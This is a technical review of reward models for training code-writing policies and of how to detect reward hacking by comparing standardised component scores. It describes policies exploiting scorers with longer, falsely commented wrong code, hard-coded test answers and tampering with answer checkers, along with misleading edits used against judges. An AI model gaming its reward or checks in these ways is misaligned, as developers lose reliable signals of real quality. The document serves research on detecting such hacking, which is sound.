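AceCodeRM worked well as a selector. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, the average over several benchmarks rose from 40.9% for a single answer to 47.7% for the best of 16 and 49.3% for the best of 64. The results on one benchmark, MBPP Plus, hint at overoptimisation. Going from 16 candidates to 64 lowered the result for all three policies, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. With a larger version of the reward model, the result fell for only one of the three. Differences this small may be due to chance, though they match the pattern that Gao and colleagues found.

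Zhu and colleagues cite *ACECODER* to support their statement that learned rewards for code often lead to instability and reward hacking. However, the abstract of *ACECODER* reports consistent gains on four benchmarks from reinforcement learning with both AceCodeRM and unit tests. These gains aren't evidence of hacking, but they don't rule it out, since a policy can improve on average while some of its programs exploit the score. The runs were also short, covering the hardest quarter of the questions once in about six hours.

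### CodeScaler

Zhu and colleagues compared AceCodeRM with unit tests, their own reward model CodeScaler, and SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model that does well on standard benchmarks. They trained two base models on the same 24,000 verified contest problems, changing only the reward. The table gives the average percentage of programs that passed all tests on four benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
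|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Unit tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler has the same architecture as SkyworkRM and was trained further from its weights. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 52,574 pairs from a unit-test run of the 8-billion-parameter model. They left out the first 100 of the run's 250 steps, so the pairs came from a policy that had already changed considerably. CodeScaler therefore learned from the kind of code that a policy writes during training, which the mechanism predicts an ordinary reward model will have trouble with.

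CodeScaler also had an advantage that another developer's reward model might not have, because its training pairs came from the same contest problems that the policies in the table trained on. On two collections of synthetic problems, CodeScaler still beat unit tests, but for the smaller model the lead was only 1.72 points on one and 0.64 on the other. The tests for those problems were also weaker. One problem, for example, allowed inputs up to 30, but its tests stopped at 9, so a program far too slow for the larger inputs passed.

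Zhu and colleagues added two safeguards around the score. The *syntax check* gives a reward of 0 to code that doesn't parse, and also to responses that split their code into several fragments. *Reward shaping* makes sure that 0 really is the lowest reward. A Bradley–Terry score $z$ can be negative, so they replace it for valid programs with

$$f(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$$

which is always positive. A score of −2 becomes 0.13, and a score of 10 stays almost exactly 10. Without this step, an unreadable program with a reward of 0 would beat any valid program with a negative score. At the start of training, 32.2% of the 8-billion-parameter model's programs had negative scores, so the policy could often have earned more by writing broken code.

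Adding both safeguards to SkyworkRM raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 29.33 to about 32.0. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler while keeping the safeguards raised it to 38.56. The change of reward model therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the total improvement, and most of the remaining work on learned rewards for code is probably also in improving the reward model.

Other ablations concern the training pairs:

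- **Code for the wrong problem.** Adding about 30% of pairs whose bad example answers a different problem lowered the average score of such mismatched code from −6.87 to −14.85. Raising the share to 50% helped little more.
- **Weaker tests.** When the pairs came from a run on synthetic problems, the resulting reward model produced a worse policy on all three benchmarks they report. The largest drop was on CodeForces, from 15.95 to 11.58.
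- **Partly correct programs.** Counting programs that passed over 70% of the tests as good examples lowered the average from 38.56 to 37.94. Zhu and colleagues blame noisy labels, but the policy improved on two benchmarks and lost mainly on one, so the case for strict labels is weak.

### Hacking or just a weak reward?

The low results for SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM don't prove that the policies exploited these reward models, because a reward model that can't distinguish good code from bad would also produce a mediocre policy. Both policies ended up better than the base model, so neither run was reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, with correctness as the true objective.

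The two explanations predict different curves. With a weak reward, correctness improves slowly or levels off, while with an exploited reward it falls as the score keeps rising. For CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues extended one run from 250 steps to 650 and found that the score and the share of correct programs rose together throughout. This is good evidence that the policy hadn't yet reached the point where further training lowers correctness, although DeepSeek-AI's run, at 10,400 steps, was 16 times as long. The result also covers only correctness, so the code could have become longer or harder to read without changing either curve.

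The clearest failure occurred in a separate run on 44,000 problems, where training with SkyworkRM collapsed. Responses became extremely long and the reward dropped rapidly. A policy exploiting the score would have earned a higher reward, so the collapse looks more like unstable training than hacking. In the same experiment, training with AceCodeRM didn't collapse, but performance declined continuously. The reported result of 32.43 is still well above the base model's 24.96, so correctness must have risen before it fell. This fits the pattern of overoptimisation, but confirming it would require AceCodeRM's own scores over the same steps.

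SkyworkRM was the best of three reward models at selecting programs but the worst as a training reward. When the models chose among eight programs from a fixed policy, SkyworkRM averaged 41.17, AceCodeRM 40.48, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of CodeScaler 38.16. When they were used to train the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 29.33 with SkyworkRM, 33.19 with AceCodeRM, and 35.40 with CodeScaler. The safeguards don't explain SkyworkRM's last place, because it still reached only 32.0 with them.

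SkyworkRM did worse once the policy could change in response to its scores, so it was not simply the worst judge of code. This is what one would expect if the policy was exploiting its errors. However, the selection test used a different policy, and CodeScaler had trained on code from the model used in the training test, so it may have judged that model's programs better from the start. Some exploitation is likely, but these results can't show how much.

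### Features that mislead a score

Even CodeScaler has errors that a policy could exploit. Zhu and colleagues looked at 347 groups in which the highest-scoring program was wrong. These programs were 28% longer than correct programs that scored highest in their groups, and they contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. Correct programs that scored lowest were half as long as wrong programs that scored lowest.

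One problem asked for the fewest swaps that would move all black balls to the right and all white balls to the left. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97. A wrong program of 661 characters, which solved the problem in the opposite direction and included explanatory comments, scored 7.53. If both appeared in the same group, GRPO would favour the wrong one.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested such weaknesses. Each item in their Aletheia-Adv suite is a short list of programs, exactly one of which passes every test, with edits designed to make the right choice harder. They began with 12 kinds of edit and tried them on language models that compare programs by reasoning in writing. For each edit, they calculated what share of the model's changes of answer went towards a wrong program. A share of 0.5 means that changes in the wrong and right directions were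 equally common.

The suite consists of the six most misleading edits, all of which add claims about the code without changing its behaviour. Some make a wrong program look better by stating that it is correct, is the official solution or was written by an experienced developer. Others make the correct program look worse by stating that it is wrong, pointing to a nonexistent error or attributing it to a junior developer. Their average shares ranged from 0.63 to 0.76. Edits to the form of the code had less effect, with renaming variables scoring 0.56 and compressing the code 0.51.

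Larger models weren't safer. When the claim that a program is the official solution changed a model's answer, the share of changes that went in the wrong direction rose from 0.58 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.85 in the 32-billion-parameter one. This share doesn't measure how often the models changed their answers. Venkatkrishna and colleagues reduced the damage by training, and their best model chose correctly on 88.0% of the unedited lists and 83.7% of the edited ones. All these models write out their reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to reward models that return only a number.

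The researchers chose these edits by hand, but training can only reinforce what the policy already sometimes writes. Comments stating that the code handles every case are common enough for training to reinforce, while claims that the code is the official solution are probably rare. If comments that admit a flaw lower a program's score, training will also make them less common, even when the flaw is real, and anyone reading the code later will have less warning of it.

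## Reward models that score one criterion each

A *component reward model* scores a single criterion, such as correctness or security. A false code comment that raises the correctness score may leave the speed or security score unchanged. This disagreement can reveal a hack, but only if the scores depend on different features of the code. Developers can obtain these scores in several ways, which differ in how much of the network the scores share. The more they share, the more easily one error can raise all of them.

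### Separate networks, output heads and prompts

The most direct design is a separate network for each criterion. The developer trains one network on pairs of programs that differ in correctness, another on pairs that differ in security, and so on. The trained networks share no weights, but they often start from the same language model, so they may miss the same flaws.

A cheaper design puts several *output heads* on one network. The network turns a task $x$ and a program $y$ into a long list of numbers, the feature vector $f(x,y)$. Each criterion $k$ has its own list of weights, $w_k$, and its score is

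$$r_k(x,y) = w_k \cdot f(x,y)$$

The third option is to put the criterion in the input. The network receives an instruction such as "judge this code for security" along with the task and the program, and the same weights produce the scores for all criteria.

| Design | What the scores share | What differs between them | Runs needed for five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Often the starting model and some of the data | All the trained weights | One through each of five networks |
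| Output heads | Everything except the last layer | The last layer's weights | One |
| Criterion prompts | All the weights | The instruction | Five through the same network |

Different heads can still produce correlated scores. Suppose the feature vector has only two entries, one for how sound the logic looks and one for how carefully the program checks its input. The correctness head uses only the first and the security head only the second. If a comment claiming that the function validates every list raises both entries, it raises both scores, even though the heads share no weights.

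### From length to nineteen objectives

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used two heads to remove a known error from a reward model for chat, its preference for long answers. They attached a quality head and a length head to a 7-billion-parameter model and trained the sum of the two scores on ordinary preference pairs. Another term in the loss pushed the heads apart:

$$|\rho(r_{\text{quality}}, L)| - \rho(r_{\text{length}}, L)$$

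Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is the correlation within a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score has a correlation of 1 with length and the quality score has a correlation of 0. A further term pushed the two weight vectors towards being perpendicular. Chen and colleagues then discarded the length head and trained the policy on the quality score alone.

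On the test set, the correlation between score and length was 0.451 for an ordinary reward model and −0.03 for the quality head, while preference accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, the quality head was not fully separated from length. It scored the better answer higher in 82.4% of pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 45.4% of pairs where it was shorter. The better answer was longer in 66% of all pairs, so the quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of them, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. If the head had been equally accurate in both groups, that figure would have been about 56%. The correlation is measured across answers to many questions, so it can be close to zero even when length, or something that goes with length, still affects which of two answers to the same question scores higher.

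The method also relies on length being easy to measure. Chen and colleagues assume that all but one of the scores have a training signal, because earlier work showed that a network can't separate such factors without labels or built-in assumptions. A developer therefore can't split an overall preference for better code into correctness, speed and security just by adding heads, because nearly every criterion needs its own labels.

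ArmoRM, the model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), gives a separate score for each of 19 objectives. Its developers took an 8-billion-parameter reward model that already predicted overall preferences, froze it, and fitted one new layer to ratings by linear regression, which can run on an ordinary CPU. A small gating network then combines the 19 scores into a single reward, with weights that depend on the prompt. Because the rest of the network stayed frozen, all 19 scores depend on features it had learned for judging overall preference, so a security flaw that those features don't capture can't affect any of the scores.

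### Joint training as a defence against hacking

Instead of freezing the network, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained the whole network together with two kinds of head. One head produces an overall score and learns from preference pairs. The other predicts ratings $a_k$ for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. With $y^+$ and $y^-$ as the better and worse answers, the loss is

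$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \big(r_k(y) - a_k\big)^2\right]$$

A preference label shows only which answer is better, while the ratings also show in what respect. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on the ratings therefore helps the shared features capture finer distinctions, which makes the overall score harder to exploit. Preference pairs, which are much easier to collect than ratings, in turn improve the features that the attribute scores rely on.

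They tested this by training a 2-billion-parameter chat policy with PPO and measuring true quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose slowly and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With the jointly trained model, the gold score rose throughout. When the training prompts came from a different source than the reward model's data, the jointly trained model still produced steady gains, but training on ODIN's quality score made the gold score fall, so removing length from the score wasn't enough. When they built the reward model from a larger base model, even the ordinary version showed no clear reward hacking on the new prompts, and joint training only raised the gold score further.

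Joint training also made the scores more accurate. On a general benchmark, the attribute scores' accuracy rose from 66.0% to 79.9% in the best case and by 4.4 to 13.0 points in three others. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's 90.4% with about 20,000 rated answers instead of 585,400. A 2-billion-parameter version's overall score rose from 64.2% to 71.0%, but it reached only 62.7% on the benchmark's reasoning questions, compared with 77.0% for the best rival. The training data was general chat, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over to code.

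For detection, joint training has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average attribute score $\bar r$ and the overall score $r$ satisfy

$$\bar r(x,y) \ge c\, r(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. They present this as an advantage, because a high overall score then guarantees a decent average across the attributes. But the guarantee concerns the attribute *scores*, not the true quality of the answer. If a policy finds an exploit that raises the overall score, the inequality limits how far the average attribute score can fall, which is the fall that a developer comparing the two would be looking for.

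How much this matters depends on ε, because the theorem assumes bounded features, and any two bounded scores satisfy an inequality of this form if ε is large enough. The theorem also allows one attribute to fall while the others rise. Still, a jointly trained model is better suited to providing the reward than to checking it.

### Themis

Paul and colleagues chose criterion prompts for Themis, a family of code reward models. The models score code on five criteria, including correctness and security, in eight languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

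About 127,000 of its more than 350,000 training pairs come from changes that developers made to public code. Each change affected a single file and had been merged into the project without later being reversed. Several language models had to agree that the change served one purpose, such as making the code faster, and a language model then wrote a task that either version could plausibly answer. Other pairs came from existing datasets or from language models, including about 55,000 in which a language model had planted bugs in working code and about 38,000 from a dataset of generated security fixes. For many of the speed and memory pairs, the better program had to be at least five times as efficient.

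Paul and colleagues first trained each network on about 110,000 general preference pairs and then on the code pairs. In 65% of the examples the prompt named exactly one criterion, in 20% it listed all of them, and in 15% there was no criterion at all. With $p$ as the criterion prompt, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ as the scores of the better program $y^+$ and the worse program, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-) - \lambda \log P(y^+ \mid p, x) + \mu\,(r^+ + r^-)^2\right]$$

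The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second rewards the network for still being able to write the better program, which is meant to keep its features from narrowing to whatever separates the training pairs. The third penalises pairs whose scores average far from zero. Paul and colleagues print this term with the opposite sign, which would encourage such scores, but they describe it as a penalty. Removing the two extra terms lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 89.78% to 87.23%, and also removing the general preference training lowered it to 85.14%.

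The table shows preference accuracy on their benchmark of 8,866 pairs. Athene-RM-70B and Skywork-Reward-V2-8B are general-purpose reward models, while CodeScaler and AceCodeRM were trained to judge correctness. Athene-RM-70B had the highest average among the earlier models.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.27 | 84.95 | 95.16 | 87.59 | 94.55 | 91.82 |
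| Themis-RM-8B | 91.75 | 83.65 | 92.04 | 86.06 | 93.34 | 89.78 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.00 | 79.98 | 86.85 | 78.79 | 87.69 | 79.26 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.69 | 67.07 | 77.16 | 75.45 | 78.30 | 81.19 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87.25 | 64.63 | 71.63 | 75.05 | 74.97 | 79.97 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.42 | 61.27 | 72.32 | 73.45 | 73.26 | 79.12 |
| ArmoRM | 79.59 | 61.96 | 58.13 | 64.71 | 61.55 | 71.76 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.48 | 55.54 | 60.55 | 59.44 | 57.62 | 71.11 |

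The average weights every pair equally, and just over half of the pairs test correctness, so it overstates the overall ability of models that are good only at correctness. AceCodeRM-7B averages 71%, but on security it is right only 57.62% of the time, not far above guessing. An earlier reward model would therefore make a poor security component. Even the smallest Themis model, although worse than AceCodeRM-7B on correctness, beats every earlier model on the other four criteria.

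Themis has an advantage on this benchmark because many of the test pairs come from the same selection process as its training pairs, though from different projects and later dates. The effect is clearest for readability, where Themis-RM-32B scores 90.23% on pairs from that process but only 59.38% on 128 pairs from another dataset, in which a code analyser had confirmed maintainability problems. CodeScaler-8B, which had no readability training, scores 57.03% on the same 128 pairs. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by several points, but the difference between 90% and 59% is too large to be due to chance. The readability score may mostly measure resemblance to the kinds of tidying that developers do in public projects, which a policy could learn to imitate without making its code easier to maintain.

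Results vary less across languages, with Themis-RM-8B scoring between 88% and 93% in all eight. In smaller experiments with 50,000 training pairs, a model trained on every language averaged 85.31%, while one trained only on Python averaged 78.62%. The Python-only model scored 86.01% on Python but 69.52% on C#, although Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small. Developers shouldn't rely on components trained only on Python to score code in other languages.

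### Pairs designed to mislead

For detection, accuracy on misleading programs matters more than accuracy on ordinary ones. Paul and colleagues measured accuracy on misleading programs with Aletheia-Adv, the suite described earlier in which false claims accompany the code. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which averages 79.97% on ordinary pairs, fell to about 57%. Themis-RM-32B scored between 81% and 83%, depending on the programming language.

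Size explains much of that lead. Themis-RM-8B scored 72% to 75%, about the same as CodeScaler-8B, which was trained only on correctness. At 4 billion parameters and below, CodeScaler usually scored slightly higher. Training on five criteria therefore didn't make the correctness judgement noticeably harder to mislead than training on correctness alone. Paul and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that reward models with criteria in their prompts are more vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

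They also had the models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems, and compared the rankings with the results of running the code. The median correlation for Themis-RM-32B, the best model, was between 0.50 and 0.54, so it often puts programs in the wrong order when it sorts many similar ones.

### What a model learns from one criterion

Paul and colleagues also trained five 8-billion-parameter models, each on the pairs for one criterion, and tested each model on all five criteria. The last row of the table gives the results for the full model.

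| Trained on | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.31 | 58.76 | 70.11 | 62.34 | 75.58 |
| Speed only | 74.91 | 82.67 | 66.48 | 60.23 | 69.32 |
| Memory only | 69.97 | 67.79 | 83.74 | 56.31 | 68.72 |
| Readability only | 76.56 | 60.19 | 70.61 | 71.11 | 67.71 |
| Security only | 78.67 | 60.09 | 73.12 | 58.77 | 87.32 |
| All five | 91.75 | 83.65 | 92.04 | 86.06 | 93.34 |

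The security-only model picks the functionally better program in 78.67% of the correctness pairs. The readability-only model appears to be more accurate on correctness (76.56%) than on readability (71.11%). If so, its readability score would mostly measure correctness.

The two percentages come from different pairs, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Many of the correctness pairs are easy, including known textbook-style problems with a planted bug, on which several reward models exceed 98%. The readability pairs are mostly edits to real projects, where the difference can be subtle. Even among the correctness pairs, CodeScaler-8B scores 99.04% on the textbook-style problems, 75.88% on real edits and 43.24% on 37 pairs in which the wrong program passes most of the tests.

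Accuracies within a column can be compared because they come from the same pairs. In every column, the model trained on that criterion is 9 to 15 points more accurate than the other four single-criterion models, so each model has learned something specific to its criterion.

They also have a lot in common. Paul and colleagues explain the transfer from correctness to the other criteria by noting that improvements in speed, readability or security often change what the code does. For example, a security fix that rejects malformed input may also stop a crash. The prompts overlap too. The correctness prompt includes handling edge cases, and the security prompt includes input validation and proper error handling. Another likely reason is that all these models learned to recognize good code in general before they were trained on a single criterion. Several general-purpose reward models score about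 79% to 80% on the correctness pairs, so the security-only model's 78.67% could come largely from its training before the security fixes. Paul and colleagues could have measured how much by testing a model with only the general preference training, but they don't report such a test.

The two accuracies in the correctness column also limit how often the correctness-only and security-only models can disagree. One is wrong on 9.69% of the pairs and the other on 21.33%, so they disagree on between 12% of the pairs, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, and 31%, if they never make the same mistake. Some disagreement is therefore normal even when no policy is exploiting either model.

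The full model is more accurate than each single-criterion model on that model's criterion, which Paul and colleagues attribute to positive transfer between criteria. But the full model was also trained on far more pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of different criteria from that of more data. With a 15-point gain for readability, a separate readability network is hard to recommend on accuracy alone, and a developer who wants independent components may have to accept less accurate ones.

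### Does the prompt separate the scores?

A Themis model uses the same weights for every criterion, so only the prompt can change the score it gives a program. Paul and colleagues trained another version without criterion prompts, which gives each program a single overall score. Its accuracy averaged 87.88%, only 1.9 points below the full model's. The full model reached 88.16% when its prompt listed every criterion. Naming the right criterion helped most for readability, where the full model was 4 points more accurate than the version without prompts.

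A single score can do this well because the two programs in a pair usually differ in one main respect. If one program is a repaired version of the other, a score for general code quality is enough to identify the repaired one, whether the repair concerned speed or security. Accuracy can therefore be high on all five criteria even if the five scores rise and fall together.

A better test would use programs on which the criteria conflict. Suppose program F returns the right number but passes the user's input to a system command, while program G handles its input safely but returns the wrong number. F should get the higher correctness score and G the higher security score. Each pair in the benchmark has only one criterion label, and the selection process removed real edits with several purposes, so the benchmark barely tests such cases. Reward hacking often produces these conflicts, because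 a policy that exploits one score gets no reward for improving the others.

### Merging models and subtracting scores

Paul and colleagues tried to make one model that judges every criterion by merging the weights of their five single-criterion models. The merged model averaged 77.07%, more than 10 points below the model trained on all the pairs without criterion prompts. On each criterion, it also scored 7 to 13 points below the model trained for that criterion alone.

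Their likely explanation is that the models' scores had very different scales, which the Bradley–Terry loss does little to prevent. Once a network orders its training pairs correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by moving the scores in each pair further apart, so their spread depends on how easy the pairs are and how long training lasts. The third term in the Themis loss doesn't solve this because it controls only the centre of each pair. It is zero for scores of 1 and −1, and also for 10 and −10. Raising its weight made the models less accurate.

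Different scales may not be the only cause. If the only problem were that one model's larger scores dominated the others, the merged model should have kept most of that model's accuracy on its own criterion. Accuracy on correctness fell least, but it still dropped from 90.31% to 83.58%. Merging combines the networks' weights instead of adding their scores, and weights that work well separately can interfere with each other.

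Because reward models score on different scales, a developer also can't subtract one model's raw score from another's. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining the inner workings of reward models, reports typical score differences of 4 to 10 units for an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

Suppose training raises the average Skywork score by 6 and lowers the average ArmoRM score by 0.06, which is a substantial fall for ArmoRM. The difference between the two scores grows by 6.06. If the ArmoRM score had risen by 0.06 instead, the difference would have grown by 5.94. These results are almost the same, even though the models disagree in the first case and agree in the second, because the difference depends almost entirely on the Skywork score.

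Scores for different criteria aren't directly comparable even when one network produces them from different prompts, because the Bradley–Terry loss used in training only compares two programs under the same prompt. A correctness score of 3 and a security score of 1 from the same Themis model don't show that a program is more correct than it is secure. To compare the scores, a developer needs to know how widely each one normally varies, for example across programs written by the reference policy.

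## When a gap between two scores is evidence of reward hacking

The *score gap* is the difference between two component scores after each has been standardised on the reference policy's programs. A large gap can have several causes, only one of which is reward hacking.

### Computing the gap

1. Choose a fixed set of tasks that training doesn't use. Have the reference policy write several programs for each task, and score every program with every component.
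2. For each component, record the average score on each task and the standard deviation of the scores around those averages.
3. At regular checkpoints during training, have the current policy write programs for the same tasks, and score them with the same unchanged components.
4. Standardise the new scores and subtract one from the other.

Let $m_k(x)$ be component $k$'s average score on task $x$ and $s_k$ its standard deviation. If training rewards component $a$, its gap with component $b$ is

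$$g(x,y) = z_a(x,y) - z_b(x,y), \qquad z_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - m_k(x)}{s_k}$$

Each task needs its own average because a reward model may score every program for one task higher than every program for another. This can happen because the Bradley–Terry loss usually compares programs for the same task.

In an invented example, the reference policy's programs for one task average 4.0 for correctness and 1.2 for maintainability, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.4. A program from the trained policy scores 10.0 and 0.6. Its correctness score is 3 standard deviations above the reference mean and its maintainability score is 1.5 below, so the gap is 4.5 standard deviations.

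How unusual a gap of 4.5 is depends on the correlation ρ between the two scores among the reference policy's programs, where the gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. If the scores are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the gap is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. If the correlation is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.89, and the same gap is 5 standard deviations from zero.

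The developer should keep both scores as well as the gap. A program whose correctness score is up 4.5 and whose maintainability score is unchanged has the same gap as the one in the example, but it is much less worrying. The exact size of an extreme score also means little, because reward models of this kind are poorly calibrated outside their normal range, as Paul and colleagues note.

The average gap at a checkpoint can hide a small number of hacks. If 5% of programs have a gap of 4.5 and the rest average zero, the overall average is only 0.225. The share of programs with a gap above some threshold is therefore worth reporting too. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar measure, but applies it to a reward model's internal representations instead of its scores. It reports the share of responses that are outliers compared with what the model wrote before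 reinforcement learning, at a significance level such as 1%.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure on medical and science questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with scores from a cheap language model judge, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another developer graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

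Yang and colleagues rely on the direction in which each score changes rather than the size of this gap, because one judge may be stricter than the other. Such a fixed bias moves a whole curve up or down, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Subtracting the reference policy's average also removes a fixed bias.

### Why a hack should produce a gap

The argument from a gap to reward hacking has four premises:

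1. The hack raises the score that training rewards.
2. The second model scores the hacked code accurately.
3. The two models don't make the same error.
4. Honest improvement would not produce the same gap.

Premises 1 to 3 explain why a hack would produce a gap. Premise 4 is needed to rule out other causes.

One objection to premise 1 is that a model can attempt reward hacking and still fail the visible tests, as Gabor and colleagues found. But training reinforces a program only if it scores above its group's average, so failed attempts should stay rare, and the hacks that spread should mostly be those that raise the score. A harder case is a task that the reference policy nearly always fails. A hack on that task might get a score that would be ordinary on an easier one, but it would still stand out from the task's own average, which is another reason to compute averages task by task.

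Premise 2 is doubtful because hacked code may differ as much from the second model's training data as from the first's. Good accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show that the second model scores hacked code correctly, since even Themis, the family of reward models with criterion prompts, was far less accurate on readability pairs from an unfamiliar source. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends testing automated judges on matched pairs, some differing by a single defect and others only by irrelevant padding. For the task of finding the second-largest number, a developer could replace the calculation in a correct program with stored answers and check that the second score falls, then add a pointless comment and check that it doesn't. This tests only hacks that the developer has thought of.

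The second model may also give low scores to anything unfamiliar, including good code. The gap would then grow as the policy changed, even without reward hacking. Yang and colleagues concede that their curves could also result from a stronger judge whose errors change with the policy. They therefore looked at which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as satisfied and how the answers had changed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

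If premise 3 fails, the gap shrinks. Suppose a false comment raises the correctness score by 3 standard deviations and the security score by 2. The gap is then only 1, which is well within the normal range if the two scores are usually unrelated. Reward models often share a starting model or training data, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem links the scores of jointly trained heads. Choosing models from different families removes one source of shared error, but Jarmak warns that it doesn't make the models independent. When two models overrate the same code, the shared error hides a hack rather than creating a false alarm, so it is a reason to distrust a small gap more than a large one.

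### The trade-off objection

Premise 4 is the hardest to defend, because code can be correct and still difficult to maintain. The program in the example might use an unusual algorithm that works for every input but takes an hour to understand. Both scores would then be accurate, and the gap would still be 4.5. A low maintainability score therefore doesn't by itself show that the correctness score is wrong.

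Such trade-offs occur in *RLPF* (2026), which trains code generators on performance feedback. When a model was trained only on correctness, 36.6% of its correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% under the full reward, which includes performance. An accurate speed component would give many of those programs low scores, even though their correctness scores are right.

Making code more readable can make it less correct even when the model has no training reward to exploit. In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026), researchers made models write more readable code by adding vectors to their internal activations, without using a training reward. Correctness declined as they strengthened the vectors, although the loss was only 0.79% in one tuned setting.

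Some trade-offs between speed and correctness are small or avoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on the chance that at least one of ten programs is correct. Two versions trained for speed scored 65.6 and 66.3, and the version trained only on correctness scored 66.3. The speed-trained versions did not yet show all of this ability in a single attempt.

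*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, found no well-documented study that used a reward model for readability and maintainability in reinforcement learning and measured the result with independent instruments. Developers therefore have little evidence of how such a model's score behaves when a policy improves without reward hacking.

The reference policy's own programs provide a rough guide. If the two scores have a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.4, a program that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean on correctness should score about 1.2 above it on maintainability. A maintainability score of −1.5 is 2.7 below that prediction, or 2.9 times the normal spread around it. If the correlation is −0.4, the predicted maintainability score is −1.2, so the same gap of 4.5 between the two scores is about what the reference policy's usual trade-off would predict. These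 predictions are uncertain because the reference policy seldom writes programs with such high correctness scores.

If both scores are accurate but developers still object to a trade-off, they should change what they reward, since retraining the correctness model would not help.

### Distinguishing a hack from a trade-off

The inference is stronger if the hack has to violate the second criterion. Program E, which stores the answers to four test lists, can be short and readable, but it can't be general because it doesn't calculate anything from its input. A model that accurately scores generality would therefore give it a low score, while an honest improvement in correctness would be unlikely to reduce generality. For wrong code with reassuring comments, a better criterion is whether the comments describe the code accurately. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes special-cased solutions as correct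 but unmaintainable, so a maintainability score might catch some stored answers, but it would also drop for many honest programs. A more specific criterion avoids some of these false alarms, but the developer has to anticipate the kind of hack to choose it.

A change in the relationship between two scores is also informative. A developer can check whether two component scores that used to rise together still do, even though they can't observe the correlation with the true objective that Laidlaw and colleagues use to define reward hacking.

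*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a gap between reward and accuracy in a model trained to answer questions by searching. The reward included separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. Reward and accuracy on held-out questions rose together early in training, then separated at step 1302 and stayed apart. However, the account's timeline records hacking at step 1000, when the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% with the reward at about 0.50. The developers doubled the maximum response length at step 1416, but the collapse recurred, and they concluded that the structure of the reward was at fault.

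Those curves compare averages over time. A developer can also calculate the correlation between the two scores across individual programs at each checkpoint, but this correlation can fall without reward hacking. When training gives nearly every program a high score, the trained score varies less, so it predicts less of the variation in the second score. If the correlation starts at 0.6 and the standard deviation of the trained score halves, the correlation drops to about 0.35 even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed. The slope of the line that predicts the second score from the trained score would stay the same, so it is a better quantity to track.

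Jarmak recommends measuring the relationship between the two scores on a fixed set of tasks, choosing the statistic before seeing the results, and putting an uncertainty interval around any change. With 200 independent programs, sampling error alone gives an observed correlation of 0.6 a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.68. The policy has to write new programs for the fixed tasks for each measurement, because unchanged reward models would give old programs the same scores. Even a clear break in the relationship could have several causes, and Jarmak lists a loophole, a change in how experts label the code, lost data and a shift in the kind of work as possibilities.

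Running the code can settle whether a particular correctness score is wrong. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses arithmetic puzzles in which a model can solve the problem or tamper with the files that check its answer. The true reward is exact and hidden from the model during training. A response counts as reward hacking if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one, so researchers don't need to infer the hack from a second score.

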